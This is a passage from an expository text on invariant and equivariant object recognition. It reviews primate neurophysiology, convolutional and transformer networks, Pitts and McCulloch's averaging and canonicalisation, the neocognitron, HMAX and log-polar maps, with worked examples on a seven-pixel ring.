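If the toy car described earlier stands next to the real one, its image is a hundredth as long, but a recogniser that is invariant to size and treats each object separately labels both "car". A viewer can tell that one is a toy from the ratio between the sizes of the two images. Walking towards the pair barely changes this ratio because both images grow by nearly the same factor, whereas enlarging only one car does change it. It is therefore more useful for recognition to be invariant to resizing the whole scene than to resizing each object independently.

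Vighneshvel and Arun (2015), in *Coding of relative size in monkey inferotemporal cortex*, looked for neurons that respond to such ratios. They recorded from 103 IT neurons in two monkeys while showing shapes made of two parts, each of which could appear at either of two sizes. Most neurons affected by size responded to the absolute size of a part, but a subpopulation responded similarly when both parts doubled in size together. They also compared each neuron's ranking of 12 shapes across versions. Among the 42 neurons with consistent preferences, the rankings agreed better between the two versions with the parts in proportion (average correlation 0.60) than between the two with the parts out of proportion (0.42). Such neurons could help a monkey judge an object's size relative to its neighbour's. However, the experiment used flat shapes on a screen, so it did not test whether the neurons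 allow for distance.

### Mirror-image confusion

People often treat mirror images as the same even when the task requires telling them apart. Corballis describes children between three and seven who confuse b with d. In an experiment by Rudel and Teuber, which Corballis also describes, three- to five-year-olds had great difficulty learning which of two mirror-image sloping bars was correct, despite constant feedback, but they easily told a horizontal bar from a vertical one. Adults make similar errors from memory. In another study, participants who had seen 2,500 pictures were as likely to call a picture familiar when it was reversed left to right as when it was unchanged.

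Up-down mirror images cause much less confusion than left-right ones. Mach noted that children confuse b with d but not b with p. *Cognitive Abilities in Malawi Cichlids (Pseudotropheus sp.)* lists octopuses, pigeons, rats, cats and rhesus monkeys among the animals that also find up-down pairs easier to tell apart, though baboons and a second group of pigeons showed no such difference.

Left-right confusion is useful because an animal's left and right profiles belong to the same animal. Corballis also offers an argument from anatomy. Suppose a perfectly symmetrical creature could say "bee" to b and "dee" to d. Its mirror image would be an identical creature that says "dee" to b and "bee" to d. The same body cannot have both habits, so no perfectly symmetrical creature can have either. Real brains are only roughly symmetrical, and most people do learn to tell the letters apart. Learning to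 read seems to suppress the confusion specifically for letters. Nakamura, Makuuchi and Nakajima (2014) note in *Mirror-image discrimination in the literate brain* that literate adults find mirror images of letters harder to recognise than mirror images of other objects.

In monkeys, some IT neurons respond more similarly to left-right mirror images than to up-down ones. Rajalingham, Kar and colleagues (2020), in *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing*, looked for the same tendency in readouts of IT activity from monkeys with no training on letters. Among all 325 pairs of different letters, the average correlation between the readouts' outputs was 0.11 for the pairs closest to being left-right mirror images and −0.03 for those closest to being up-down ones. They call this modest evidence of the tendency, and no pair was an exact mirror image.

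Some trained networks develop the same bias. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, measured it in VGG-16, a CNN trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. At each layer they calculated

(d_UD − d_LR) / (d_UD + d_LR),

where d_UD is the distance between the network's responses to an image and its up-down reflection, and d_LR is the same for left-right reflection. The index is positive when left-right mirror images are the more alike. It rose through the layers of the trained network but not through a copy with random weights, which points to training as the cause.

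Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, worked out how this can happen. They showed a CNN called AlexNet nine views of each object, from one profile to the other, and scored how far the network distinguished the views while treating mirrored views alike. For faces, chairs, airplanes, tools and animals, the score stayed below 0.1 in the convolutional layers and jumped above 0.6 in the layer that first combines information from the whole image. Their explanation is that learning to recognise symmetrical objects makes the feature maps approximately equivariant to left-right reflection. If g is the reflection, f the feature maps and h a pooling step that ignores position, then

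h(f(gx)) = h(g f(x)) = h(f(x)),

so pooling turns equivariance into invariance, just as taking the maximum of the corner map did for shifts. The vision transformer they tested did not show the effect.

### Keeping the pose alongside the shape

An equivariant representation avoids over-invariance because it keeps information about orientation, reflection and size that later stages can use or ignore. For example, it could give b, d, p and q one code for their common shape, a stem with a bowl, and a second code for each letter's orientation and reflection. A packing machine could use only the first code, while a reading program could use both. A later stage can tell a square from a diamond by correcting the figure's orientation on the retina for the tilt of the head, and a toy car from a real one by combining image size with distance.

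Evidence from brain damage suggests that people process identity and orientation partly separately. *Interpreting the orientation of objects* (Harris, 2024) reviews patients, most with damage to the right parietal lobe, who recognise objects but cannot tell which way up they are. Three of them could recognise an upside-down penguin but were as likely as not to say it was the right way up. The separation may not be complete. Another patient, E.L., easily named line drawings of rotated objects but had severe difficulty with rotated silhouettes, which suggests that E.L. relied on distinctive inner features and not on a rotation-invariant description of the whole shape.

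The first drawback of keeping pose is the space it takes up. A layer that records every feature at 36 orientations holds 36 times as many numbers as one that pools over them, and 72 times as many if it also records reflections. A short pose code, such as an angle and a scale, takes up far less space, but the system has to compute it relative to an agreed upright orientation. An unfamiliar shape may have no obvious upright, and a square has four equally good ones.

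Pose can also become attached to the wrong shape. Harris reports that healthy people quickly identify an object from a brief display, but that perceiving its orientation takes longer and requires attention. When several objects appear in quick succession, people sometimes combine the identity of one with the orientation of another. A learner that receives both pose and shape can also mistake one for the other if its few examples happen to differ in both, as with the two-neuron code described earlier.

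### Mental rotation in vision transformers

Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025), in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, tested how much pose information large vision transformers keep. They adapted a task from Shepard and Metzler's 1971 study, in which people judged whether two pictures showed the same block figure rotated or a figure and its mirror image.

Mason and colleagues argue that a completely rotation-invariant embedding (the list of numbers a network produces for an image) is unsuitable for this task because it discards orientation. However, no rotation turns a left hand into a right one, so an embedding could in principle ignore every rotation and still record handedness. A list of the distances between an object's parts could not record handedness, because those distances are the same in the mirror image. In practice, a network given one flat picture has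 to work out which parts are nearer before it can tell an object's handedness, and that requires information about viewpoint.

The researchers built seven sets of 20,000 image pairs. Half the pairs showed a rotated match and half a mirrored one. Two sets showed block figures, three showed strings of characters, and two showed fruit on a table. The researchers tested twelve vision transformers, three sizes from each of four families. ViT had learned from category labels, CLIP from captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 from matching altered versions of the same image, without labels. For each layer, the researchers averaged the numbers for all the patches in each image and trained a small classifier to compare the two averages in a pair. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

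When two views of a block figure differed only by a rotation around the vertical axis, every network did better than chance at some layer. When the height of the viewpoint could also change, only the largest DINOv3 managed the task, and only around layer 18. Larger differences in angle made the task harder, as they do for people. Networks trained on labels generally did worse, perhaps because training to sort images into categories rewards ignoring pose.

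Middle layers usually did better than final ones. In the largest DINOv2 and DINOv3 models, the embeddings of a block figure rotated through 360 degrees formed a smooth ring ordered by angle at layer 16, but not at layer 3. This is close to what equivariance requires, since each turn of the object moves its embedding predictably around the ring. The classifier's success shows that the information can be extracted from the embeddings with training, but not that the networks use it.

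### How equivariance and invariance change with depth

Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, measured the two properties separately at each layer. They recorded a layer's activity for a set of images and for transformed copies, and treated each location in the feature maps as a variable. A statistical method called canonical correlation analysis then found weighted combinations of locations, w for the originals and v for the copies, whose activity correlated as strongly as possible. With r such pairs and ρ for the correlation within each pair, the scores are

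S_equiv = (1/r) Σ ρᵢ

S_inv = (1/r) Σ ρᵢ |cos(wᵢ, vᵢ)|.

The equivariance score, S_equiv, is high if a linear rule can recover the transformed activity from the original. The invariance score, S_inv, is high only if the two sets of weights also match, so that the same locations do the same job before and after the transformation. Since a cosine never exceeds 1 in size, S_inv cannot exceed S_equiv. In a check with directly transformed activity, equivariance stayed above 0.85 while invariance dropped sharply. Unrelated random activity scored near zero on both.

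ResNet-18, a CNN trained on small photographs in 100 categories, was tested with random rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts of up to 5 percent of the image and size changes of up to 10 percent. Its equivariance was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while its invariance rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. In ResNet-101, a deeper CNN, equivariance fell from 0.94 to 0.51, but invariance reached only 0.14 at the output. In a vision transformer, equivariance rose from 0.44 to about 0.59 in the middle layers, then fell to 0.47, and invariance stayed between 0.03 and 0.06.

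Equivariance and invariance sometimes increased together. Data augmentation with the same kinds of transformation raised ResNet-18's equivariance from about 0.45 to 0.62 in the deeper layers, and its invariance from about 0.28 to 0.41 in the deepest layers. At the end of its shared layers, a network trained both to name objects and to mark out their pixels also scored higher on both measures than networks trained on either task alone.

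A network with a low equivariance score may still encode the pose in a form that no linear rule can recover. The transformations were too small to turn a 6 into a 9, so the scores cannot show whether a network would confuse the two digits. The peak in the transformer's middle layers does fit the mental-rotation results, where pose was also easiest to read before the final layers.

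## Two ways to compute an invariant: averaging and reduction to a standard form

In *How We Know Universals* (1947), Pitts and McCulloch described two ways for a network of neurons to recognise a figure in any pose. The network can average some property of the figure over all its poses, or move the figure to a standard pose before examining it. Most later methods use one of these ideas, and some combine them.

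### Averaging over every pose

Let φ be an image, in the form of a pattern of activity on a sheet of neurons, and let G be a group of N transformations. Let f be any rule that turns a pattern into a number, such as the brightness at one point or the number of corners in the upper half. The network makes a transformed copy Tφ for every T in the group, applies f to each copy and averages the results:

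a = (1/N) Σ f[Tφ].

If the figure appears in another pose, the input is Sφ for some S in the group, and the average becomes (1/N) Σ f[TSφ]. As T runs through the group, TS also takes each value in the group exactly once. The sum therefore contains the same N numbers in a different order, and a does not change. With the four quarter turns, for example, the network adds up f at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If someone turns the figure by 90 degrees first, the network adds the same four values in the order 90, 180, 270 and 0 degrees.

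The proof works for any f, however uninformative. If f is the brightness at one point, averaging over shifts gives only the average brightness of the image. Pitts and McCulloch noted that a complete description of a figure generally takes a set of averages with as many dimensions as the original sheet, though a nervous system that needs less information can use fewer.

The set of averages need not look like the figure. Pitts and McCulloch imagined a sheet that responds only to corners and accumulates activity while a square grows and shrinks. The four corners trace four spokes from a common centre, and this pattern represents "square" at any size.

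The simplest network of this kind needs N sheets of neurons, one for each transformed copy, and a separate circuit to compute each f on each sheet. For 10 sizes and 100 properties, that makes 1,000 circuits. Pitts and McCulloch thought that this usually required too many neurons to be plausible, so they proposed using fewer neurons and more time. In their scheme, the sheets stay silent until they receive an extra signal, which sweeps through them one at a time. Each sheet then passes its copy to a single shared sheet, where 100 circuits process the copies one after another and add up the results.

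They called this principle the exchangeability of time and space. The delay grows with the number of transformations. At their estimate of about a millisecond per synaptic delay, scanning 10 sizes would add about 10 milliseconds, but scanning the 144,000 combinations of position, size and orientation counted earlier would take about 144 seconds. They suggested that the alpha rhythm, a brain wave of about ten cycles a second, performs the scan. Each scan would then take about 100 milliseconds, which is too slow to explain how people recognise images shown less than 100 milliseconds apart.

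### Moving the figure to a standard pose

Canonicalisation avoids the many copies by transforming the input once, to a standard pose. Pitts and McCulloch illustrated it with eye movements. They proposed that the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain that helps to steer the eyes, computes the centre of gravity of the brightness in the visual field. Measured from the point of gaze, its horizontal coordinate is

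x̄ = Σ x φ(x, y) / Σ φ(x, y),

and the vertical coordinate ȳ has the same form. The colliculus then drives the eye muscles at a rate proportional to x̄ and ȳ. As the eyes turn towards the centre of gravity, both numbers shrink, and the eyes stop when both reach zero. A square that appears anywhere in the field ends up in the middle.

Because this is a feedback loop, it doesn't need an accurate measure of distance. The eyes will come to rest on the target as long as the two numbers controlling them increase with the horizontal and vertical displacement and are zero when the displacement is zero. As evidence, Pitts and McCulloch cited Julia Apter's experiments on cats. Apter applied strychnine, which makes neurons more excitable, to one point on the colliculus and flashed a diffuse light. The cat's gaze turned to nearly the same place in the visual field that normally sends signals to that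 point. This supports a link between places on the colliculus and directions of gaze, but it doesn't show that the colliculus computes a centre of gravity.

To reduce a figure to a standard form, a network measures how far the figure's pose is from a chosen standard, applies a transformation that reduces the error, and repeats until no error remains. The network then has the whole figure, not just some averages, and can recover the original pose from the transformation it applied.

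Reduction to a standard form depends on estimating the pose correctly. Suppose the eyes centre a figure by moving to the centre of gravity of the brightness. A figure with a total brightness of 3 lies at the centre of gaze, and a lamp with a brightness of 1 lights up 8 degrees to the right. The centre of gravity is now (3 × 0 + 1 × 8)/4 = 2 degrees to the right, so the eyes move away from the figure. A later stage that requires centred figures cannot correct the error. Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, described the same difficulty in machines that read printed characters. Most of them needed the character in a standard position, which was very hard to arrange when the image contained noise or distortion.

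Some figures have no single best pose to estimate. A square, for example, has four equally good upright poses. A rule that works for most figures can also jump between poses for others. If the rule is to turn a triangle until its longest side is at the bottom, and the sides are 10, 9.9 and 6 centimetres, a tiny distortion can make the second side the longest and leave the triangle in a very different pose. A neural network can learn to estimate the pose, which changes how often the estimate is wrong, but a wrong estimate still has the same effect.

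### Two patterns on a ring of seven pixels

A small example shows the strengths and weaknesses of both methods. Seven pixels, numbered 0 to 6, form a ring, and the only transformations are the seven shifts around it.

```
position   0 1 2 3 4 5 6

A          # # . # . . .
B          # . # # . . .
```

B is the mirror image of A. No shift turns one into the other, because the steps between lit pixels, going round the ring, are 1, 2 and 4 in A but 2, 1 and 4 in B.

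If f is the brightness at position 0, the average over all shifts is 3/7 for both patterns. A richer choice is the product x(0)x(d), which is 1 only if the pixels at positions 0 and d are both lit. Its average over all shifts is the number of lit pairs a distance d apart, divided by seven. The pairs are as follows:

| Distance d | Lit pair in A | Lit pair in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 2 and 3 |
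| 2 | 1 and 3 | 0 and 2 |
| 3 | 0 and 3 | 0 and 3 |

Distances 4, 5 and 6 give the same pairs, measured the other way round the ring. Every pair average is therefore 1/7 for both A and B, so no combination of these averages can distinguish A from B.

Summing the triple product x(i)x(i+1)x(i+3) over the ring distinguishes A from B. The sum is 1 for A, from the term with i = 0, and 0 for B, because no lit pixel in B has lit pixels both one and three places further on.

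There are 35 patterns with three of the seven pixels lit, and they form five orbits of seven patterns each. The average of single pixels is the same for all five orbits. Pair averages distinguish all the orbits except those of A and B, which the triple product separates. Averaging guarantees invariance, but the result is selective only if f is rich enough.

The weakness of pairs also affects flat images. Turning a figure by 180 degrees swaps the two ends of every pair of lit pixels but doesn't change the length or direction of the line between them. Averages of pair products over shifts therefore cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9 that is an exact half turn of it, even though the averaging covers no rotations.

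Canonicalisation separates A and B easily. One rule is to shift the ring until the first lit pixel after the longest dark stretch is at position 0. The drawing shows both patterns in this standard pose, and the rule returns every shifted copy to it. But suppose noise lights up the pixel at position 6 of A. The longest dark stretch is now positions 4 and 5, so the rule moves the stray pixel to position 0 and the rest of the pattern one place along, which gives lit pixels at 0, 1, 2 and 4. This differs from both the stored A and the stored B in three pixels, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison ends in a tie. Without the mistaken shift, the noisy pattern would have differed from A in one pixel and from B in three.

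The triple product handles this case correctly. It still gives 1 for the noisy pattern, while the matching product for B, x(i)x(i+2)x(i+3), gives 0. Averaging does not require finding where the pattern starts, so a stray pixel cannot cause an error in that step.

### Invariants that lose only the pose

The product that separated A from B works because its three positions fit A. A general method can't rely on knowing the shapes in advance, but it can use every triple product at once:

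T(a, b) = Σ x(i) x(i+a) x(i+b), for all a and b.

This is the triple correlation. Sanborn and Miolane (2023), in *A General Framework for Robust G-Invariance in G-Equivariant Networks*, explain that it is complete, which means that two signals have the same triple correlation only if one is a transformed copy of the other. It is also the lowest-degree polynomial invariant that is complete. Completeness requires the signal to have no zero Fourier coefficients, which give the strength and alignment of the waves that add up to the signal. A and B meet this condition, and Sanborn and Miolane argue that real images with noise almost certainly do too.

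Common forms of pooling are far from complete. Sanborn and Miolane point out that the maximum and the average also stay the same under changes that should affect the result, such as shuffling the pixels. On the ring, the largest pixel value is 1 for every pattern except the completely dark one.

The triple correlation takes a lot of computation. A 100 by 100 pixel image whose opposite edges are joined has 10,000 shifts, and so 100 million pairs of a and b. Swapping a and b doesn't change the result, which leaves about 50 million sums of 10,000 products each. *The Selective G-Bispectrum and its Inversion* (2024) reduces the computation by using only some entries of the bispectrum, the Fourier version of the triple correlation. According to *bispectrum* (2026), a small subset of the entries is enough to identify a typical signal up to its pose.

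### Moving the detector instead of the image

The network that Pitts and McCulloch described makes copies of the image. A brain can avoid this if f compares the image with a template t, which is a stored pattern of weights, by multiplying them point by point and adding up the products. If the image shifts by k, the result is

Σ φ(p − k) t(p) = Σ φ(q) t(q + k).

Comparing a shifted image with a fixed template gives the same number as comparing the original image with the template shifted the other way. The system can therefore apply N detectors for the same feature, each at a different position, to one image instead of making N shifted copies of the image. The same holds for rotation. When the image is enlarged by a factor s, the two results differ by a factor of s², which the system can correct by weighting detectors according to their size.

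Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, found cells that fit this arrangement. They classified 233 of 303 cells as simple and 70 as complex. A simple cell's receptive field consists of side-by-side strips, and light excites the cell in some strips and inhibits it in others. Simple cells usually responded best to a slit or an edge at the right place and angle, and turning a slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually reduced the response greatly. Complex cells also responded best to a particular orientation, but their responses depended much less on position. One responded to a horizontal slit almost anywhere in a receptive field 3 degrees across, though it fired when the light went off in the upper half and when it came on in the lower half.

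Hubel and Wiesel explained this tolerance by the pooling of simple cells described earlier, which is Pitts and McCulloch's average with an edge detector as f and a small range of shifts as the transformations. Hubel and Wiesel added that a cell fed by complex cells could respond to a whole form over a range of positions, so the brain would not need thousands of cells for each form. They called the scheme tentative and had no direct evidence of the wiring. Fukushima later noted that some complex cells receive direct input from the thalamus, which contradicts a strict hierarchy.

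### The neocognitron

Fukushima's neocognitron, a computer model, repeats this arrangement several times. It alternates layers of S-cells, which detect features as simple cells do, with layers of C-cells, which pool as complex cells do. The S-cells in one group detect the same feature at different positions, and a C-cell responds strongly whenever at least one S-cell in its area does. The next layer of S-cells detects combinations of C-cell responses. C-cells in the early layers each cover a small area of the image, and those in the last layer each cover the whole image.

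Pooling in small steps preserves the arrangement of features. An L and a T can both consist of one vertical and one horizontal bar. A network that pooled bars over the whole image in a single step would find the same two bars in each and could not tell the letters apart. If it pools over a few pixels, the next layer can still detect whether the bars meet at a corner or in the middle, and it will tolerate slight distortion of the letter. After Fukushima repeatedly showed the model a set of unlabelled patterns, each pattern activated just one C-cell in the last layer, regardless of the pattern's position. One parameter sets how closely a feature must match before an S-cell responds, and Fukushima chose its value as a compromise between separating similar patterns and tolerating distortion.

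Convolutional networks kept the neocognitron's alternation of shared detectors with pooling or subsampling, along with its least biological feature, identical weights within each group of detectors. The neocognitron's training program selects the most active S-cell in a group and copies its weight changes to the others. Fukushima admitted that nobody knew whether real synapses do anything similar. *Invariant visual object recognition* calls this copying biologically implausible because learning at a synapse must depend on signals available there. The neocognitron therefore shows that a hierarchy of this kind can compute an invariant, but not how a brain could develop such a hierarchy.

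### Sum or maximum

A pooling unit can add up the responses of its detectors or take the largest. Both results are invariant for the reason that Pitts and McCulloch gave, since reordering a list of numbers changes neither their sum nor their maximum. Their selectivity differs, however. Suppose that a detector shaped like pattern A sits at each of the seven positions on the ring and counts the lit pixels beneath it:

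| Pattern | Counts at positions 0 to 6 | Sum | Sum of squares | Sum of cubes | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 9 | 15 | 33 | 3 |
| B | 2, 1, 2, 1, 1, 0, 2 | 9 | 15 | 27 | 2 |

The sum depends only on single pixels and the sum of squares only on pairs, so neither separates the patterns. The sum of cubes depends on triples and does separate them. The maximum also separates them, and it fits the averaging framework because the pth root of the average of f^p approaches the largest value of f as p grows.

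Riesenhuber and Poggio chose the maximum for their model of object recognition in the cortex, now known as HMAX. Like the neocognitron, it alternates layers that match templates with layers that pool. They argued that a unit has to signal a feature reliably even when other things appear in its receptive field, which a unit that sums its inputs cannot do. For example, with ten detectors for a vertical bar, a single bar might produce a response of 1 in one detector and 0 in the rest, while a patch of texture without any such bar produces 0.3 in all ten. A unit that sums these responses would respond more to the texture (3) than to the bar (1), while a unit that takes the maximum would respond more to the bar (1) than to the texture (0.3). A sum also tends to grow as a figure gets larger and excites more detectors. Some evidence from the brain favours the maximum: when two gratings appear together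 in the receptive field of a V4 cell, its response tends to be closer to the stronger of its responses to each grating alone than to their sum.

The maximum cannot distinguish A from a ring with all seven pixels lit, because the A-shaped detector counts 3 at every position on that ring, the same as its best score for A. Inhibition fixes this by subtracting the number of lit pixels outside the detector's three positions, so the best score for A is still 3 but the fully lit ring scores 3 − 4 = −1. Simple cells appear to do something similar, since Hubel and Wiesel found that diffuse light over the whole receptive field had little or no effect on them.

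A model that pools each feature over a wide area might also mistake a scrambled picture for the original, but in simulations HMAX's response fell steeply as the picture was cut into smaller pieces and shuffled. The model uses so many overlapping features that almost any shuffling destroys some of them.

The maximum also gives information about pose, because the position and size of the detector with the strongest response indicate where the figure is and how large it is. Lindeberg's theory uses this for size: receptive fields of many sizes cover the same place, and the system selects the size that gives the strongest response. If the image doubles in size, the peak moves to a receptive field twice as wide, but with suitable weighting its height stays the same. The height is therefore invariant to size, and the selected size is the kind of estimate required for canonicalisation.

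### Turning size and rotation into shifts

Pooling over shifts is the simplest kind to build because the detectors only have to be placed side by side. With a log-polar map, the same pooling can also handle changes of size and rotation. The map takes each image point, at distance r and direction θ from a chosen centre, and plots it at (ln r, θ). Enlarging the image about the centre by a factor s adds ln s to ln r for every point, and rotating it about the centre by an angle α adds α to θ. A change of size therefore becomes a shift along one axis, and a rotation becomes a shift along the other. If the image doubles in size, for example, points 2 and 5 degrees from the centre both move by ln 2, or about 0.69.

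Pitts and McCulloch used the same principle for sound. Successive octaves occupy equal distances along the auditory cortex, as they do on a piano keyboard, so playing a chord at a higher pitch shifts its pattern of activity along the cortex without changing the pattern's shape.

The map from the retina to V1 is approximately log-polar. *Combining contour and region for closed boundary extraction of a shape* explains this by the spacing of the ganglion cells, which carry signals out of the eye. Their density along a line falls roughly as 1/r with distance r from the centre of gaze. If every cell gets equal space in the cortex, distance along the cortex grows as the integral of 1/r, which is ln r.

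In 1977, Eric Schwartz proposed the formula w = k log(z + a), where z is a complex number that gives a point's position in the visual field, w is its position in the cortex, and k sets the scale. The constant a keeps the logarithm finite at the centre of gaze. *Modeling Magnification and Anisotropy in the Primate Foveal Confluence* calls the formula a surprisingly good approximation, at least for the central part of the visual field. *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects* uses it for human V1, with a set to 0.5 degrees. However, *2D-mapping of visual field to cortex* (2007) found that it fits human V1 particularly poorly close to the fovea, the small area of sharpest vision at the centre of gaze.

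Even if the formula were exact, the constant a would prevent a change of size from producing a uniform shift in the cortex for small figures at the centre of gaze. With a equal to 0.5 degrees and k equal to 1, a point that moves outwards along the horizontal midline from 10 to 20 degrees shifts by 0.67 in the cortex, close to the 0.69 of a true log-polar map. From 0.5 to 1 degree it shifts by only 0.41, and from 0.1 to 0.2 degrees by 0.15. Since people look straight at the things they want to recognise, small figures usually fall where the cortical map is least like a log-polar map. Rotation is further complicated because each half of the brain maps the opposite half of the visual field, so part of a rotating figure passes from one map to the other.

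A log-polar map also does poorly when the figure is not at its centre. A bar that extends from 1 to 3 degrees covers a length of ln 3, or 1.10, on the map. Moved out to between 9 and 11 degrees, it covers only 0.20. Enlarging a figure about its own middle doesn't produce a shift either. If a bar from 3 to 5 degrees doubles in length about its midpoint, its ends move to 2 and 6 degrees. On the map, the inner end moves inwards by 0.41 and the outer end outwards by 0.18.

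The system therefore has to centre the map on the figure first, for instance by moving the eyes. Centring errors matter most for small figures. If the gaze lands 0.2 degrees from the centre of a circle with a radius of 1 degree, the circle's edge lies between 0.8 and 1.2 degrees away, and its image on the map varies between −0.22 and 0.18 instead of being a straight line at 0. For a circle with a radius of 10 degrees, the same error shifts the line by only 0.02 either way.

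The vision researcher Cavanagh proposed removing position by calculation, using a Fourier transform of the whole image followed by a log-polar map of the result. The strengths of the Fourier waves don't change when the image shifts, so the combination would be invariant to position, size and rotation. *Cortical Anatomy, Size Invariance, and Spatial Frequency Analysis* objects that a Fourier transform of the whole image is inconsistent with what is known of primate vision, whereas the logarithmic map exists in the anatomy and is what simplifies size and rotation. The scheme also has a problem with selectivity, because the wave strengths contain the same information as the pair averages and are therefore identical for A and B on the ring.

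When a figure grows, its pattern of activity moves across the map in V1, so a later stage still has to pool over the different positions to produce invariance. A convolutional network can supply this stage if it receives log-polar images. *Foveated Retinotopy Improves Classification and Localization in Convolutional Neural Networks* takes this approach.

### Why an average over sizes must stop somewhere

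A full turn returns a figure to its starting orientation, and a full shift around a ring returns it to its starting position. Changes of size have no such cycle, because a figure can always be made larger or smaller. So no finite set of enlargements is a group, except the set containing only the one that changes nothing. This contradicts Pitts and McCulloch, who wrote that the group can always be finite because a sheet has a finite number of neurons.

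Take the five factors ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4, and average f over copies of a figure enlarged by each. If the figure itself doubles in size, the copies correspond to ½, 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the original. Four of the five terms only change places, but the term for ¼ disappears and one for 8 takes its place. The average therefore changes by

(f[8φ] − f[¼φ]) / 5,

where 8φ and ¼φ are the figure at eight times and a quarter of its original size. The change is zero if f gives no response at either of these sizes. If f responds only to figures 2 degrees wide, for example, the five copies include one of the right size for figures 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 degrees wide, and the average is the same for all of them. A figure 16 degrees wide would need a factor of ⅛, which the set does not contain, so its average is 0.

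The log-polar map has similar limits. The logarithm of distance approaches minus infinity near the centre, so *Near-optimal combination of disparity across a log-polar scaled visual field* leaves out all points within a small radius of it. If a map covers distances from 0.5 to 32 degrees, a ring-shaped figure between 1 and 4 degrees from the centre can grow eightfold before its outer edge leaves the map, but it can shrink only by half before its inner edge enters the central gap.

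Adding smaller and smaller copies would not extend the range indefinitely either. In Lindeberg's theory, blurring operations form only a semi-group, meaning they can be combined but not always reversed. Enlarging a blurred image does not restore its lost detail.

The HMAX model shows the effect of a limited range. Its largest edge detectors are about four times as wide as its smallest. After learning an object at a single size, its units tolerated size changes over an average range of 2.1 doublings, which is also a factor of about four.

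## Changes of position and size in primate and human vision

Units in the HMAX model tolerated about a fourfold change of size, but neurons in IT cortex differ much more from one another in their tolerance. Ito, Tamura and colleagues (1995), in *Size and position invariance of neuronal responses in monkey inferotemporal cortex*, recorded from single cells in the anterior part of IT cortex, worked out which feature drove each cell, and then varied the size and position of the image. They found that 21 percent of the cells responded over a size range of more than four octaves (a sixteenfold change) and 43 percent over less than two octaves (a fourfold change). A mug's image grows roughly sixteenfold when the mug moves from 4 metres away to 25 centimetres away.

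The best size also varied across cells, from 1.7 to 30 degrees along the longest axis. Cells with narrow ranges can therefore together cover a wide range of sizes, and their activity indicates how large the image is. Ito and colleagues suggested that anterior IT may process images in both size-dependent and size-independent ways.

### How large IT receptive fields are

In early recordings from anaesthetised monkeys, IT neurons had very large receptive fields that usually included the centre of gaze. Op de Beeck and Vogels (2000), in *Spatial Sensitivity of Macaque Inferior Temporal Neurons*, mapped the fields of 72 neurons in three awake monkeys. While the monkey looked at a fixed point, they showed each neuron's preferred shape, 3.3 degrees across, at 56 positions spaced 4 degrees apart. They defined field width as the square root of the area in which the neuron gave at least half its maximum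 response. The widths ranged from 2.8 to 26 degrees, with a mean of 10.3. Neurons close together could have very different widths, ranging from 2.8 to 16.1 degrees among 15 neurons at one recording site.

Most neurons responded best at or near the centre of gaze and progressively less further out. The eye's finer resolution at the centre does not explain this preference. When Op de Beeck and Vogels blurred the shapes, the average response of 22 neurons that preferred the centre was still stronger to a heavily blurred shape there than to a sharp one in the periphery, usually 12 degrees out. Larger shapes widened the receptive fields, from a mean of 9 degrees to 12 in the 13 neurons tested with shapes two or three times as large.

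These neurons' fields differ in width and centre, and their responses fall off smoothly, so a group of them can signal where a shape is, like the pair in the earlier example.

Some receptive fields seem to be smaller still. DiCarlo and Maunsell (2003), in *Anterior Inferotemporal Neurons of Monkeys Engaged in Object Recognition*, trained two monkeys to identify four small shapes, each about 0.6 degrees wide, by looking towards one of four corners of a screen. Each shape appeared at the centre of gaze or 1.5 degrees to its left or right. The monkeys were about equally fast and accurate at all three positions, but among 146 neurons, the median response fell by about 60 percent between positions. Of these neurons, 52 percent did not respond at all at one or more positions.

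The field widths in the earlier study predict a much smaller drop, of at most about 17 percent between the three positions for a neuron with a bell-shaped field of average width that peaks at one of them. DiCarlo and Maunsell ruled out eye movements, the fineness of the shapes' detail and a failure to test the centre of the field as explanations for the difference. They suggested that position sensitivity may depend strongly on the size of the object, or that long practice at fixed positions or the presence of neighbouring shapes may increase it. Fields are wider for larger shapes, which fits the first suggestion, but their experiment did not distinguish among the three.

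When a shape appeared to one side, the monkeys made a small eye movement towards it on about 97 percent of trials, after about 140 milliseconds, although nobody had trained them to. The experimenters removed the shape during the movement, so the monkeys had to identify it from its first position on the retina.

### Response strength and shape preference

A weaker response after a shift does little harm to recognition if the neuron still prefers the same shapes. In DiCarlo and Maunsell's experiment, each neuron's ranking of the shapes stayed largely the same at the three positions. Ito and colleagues also found that neurons mostly kept their selectivity for shape across the sizes and positions that excited them, though half the neurons showed small but statistically significant changes in selectivity.

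*Spatial Modulation of Primate Inferotemporal Responses by Eye Position* reports that the position of a shape on the retina affected the responses of 62 percent of 143 cells, and that in 39 percent the effect of position depended on which shape appeared. A cell can show such an interaction and still prefer the same shape at each position. For example, a cell might fire at 20 and 10 spikes per second for two shapes at one position, and at 10 and 5 for the same shapes at another. The difference shrinks from 10 to 5 spikes per second, which the statistical test can register as an interaction, but the cell still fires twice as fast for the first shape.

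A neuron can thus respond to only a narrow range of sizes and positions and still have a stable shape preference. *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions* reports that the most selective neurons, which kept their shape preferences better than others, were also the most narrowly tuned to size and position.

In a 2008 experiment, however, Cox and DiCarlo taught a monkey to identify four new objects at one position on the retina, and it did no better than chance when the objects appeared 4 degrees away. They also found that more IT cells distinguished the objects at the trained position than at the displaced one. Selectivity learned at one position may therefore not transfer to another, even when the monkey's neurons tolerate shifts of familiar shapes.

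Tolerance also grows along the visual pathway in rats. In the recordings by Tafazoli, Safaai and colleagues described earlier, a later visual area generalised to new views better than V1 did.

### Neurons that respond to proportions

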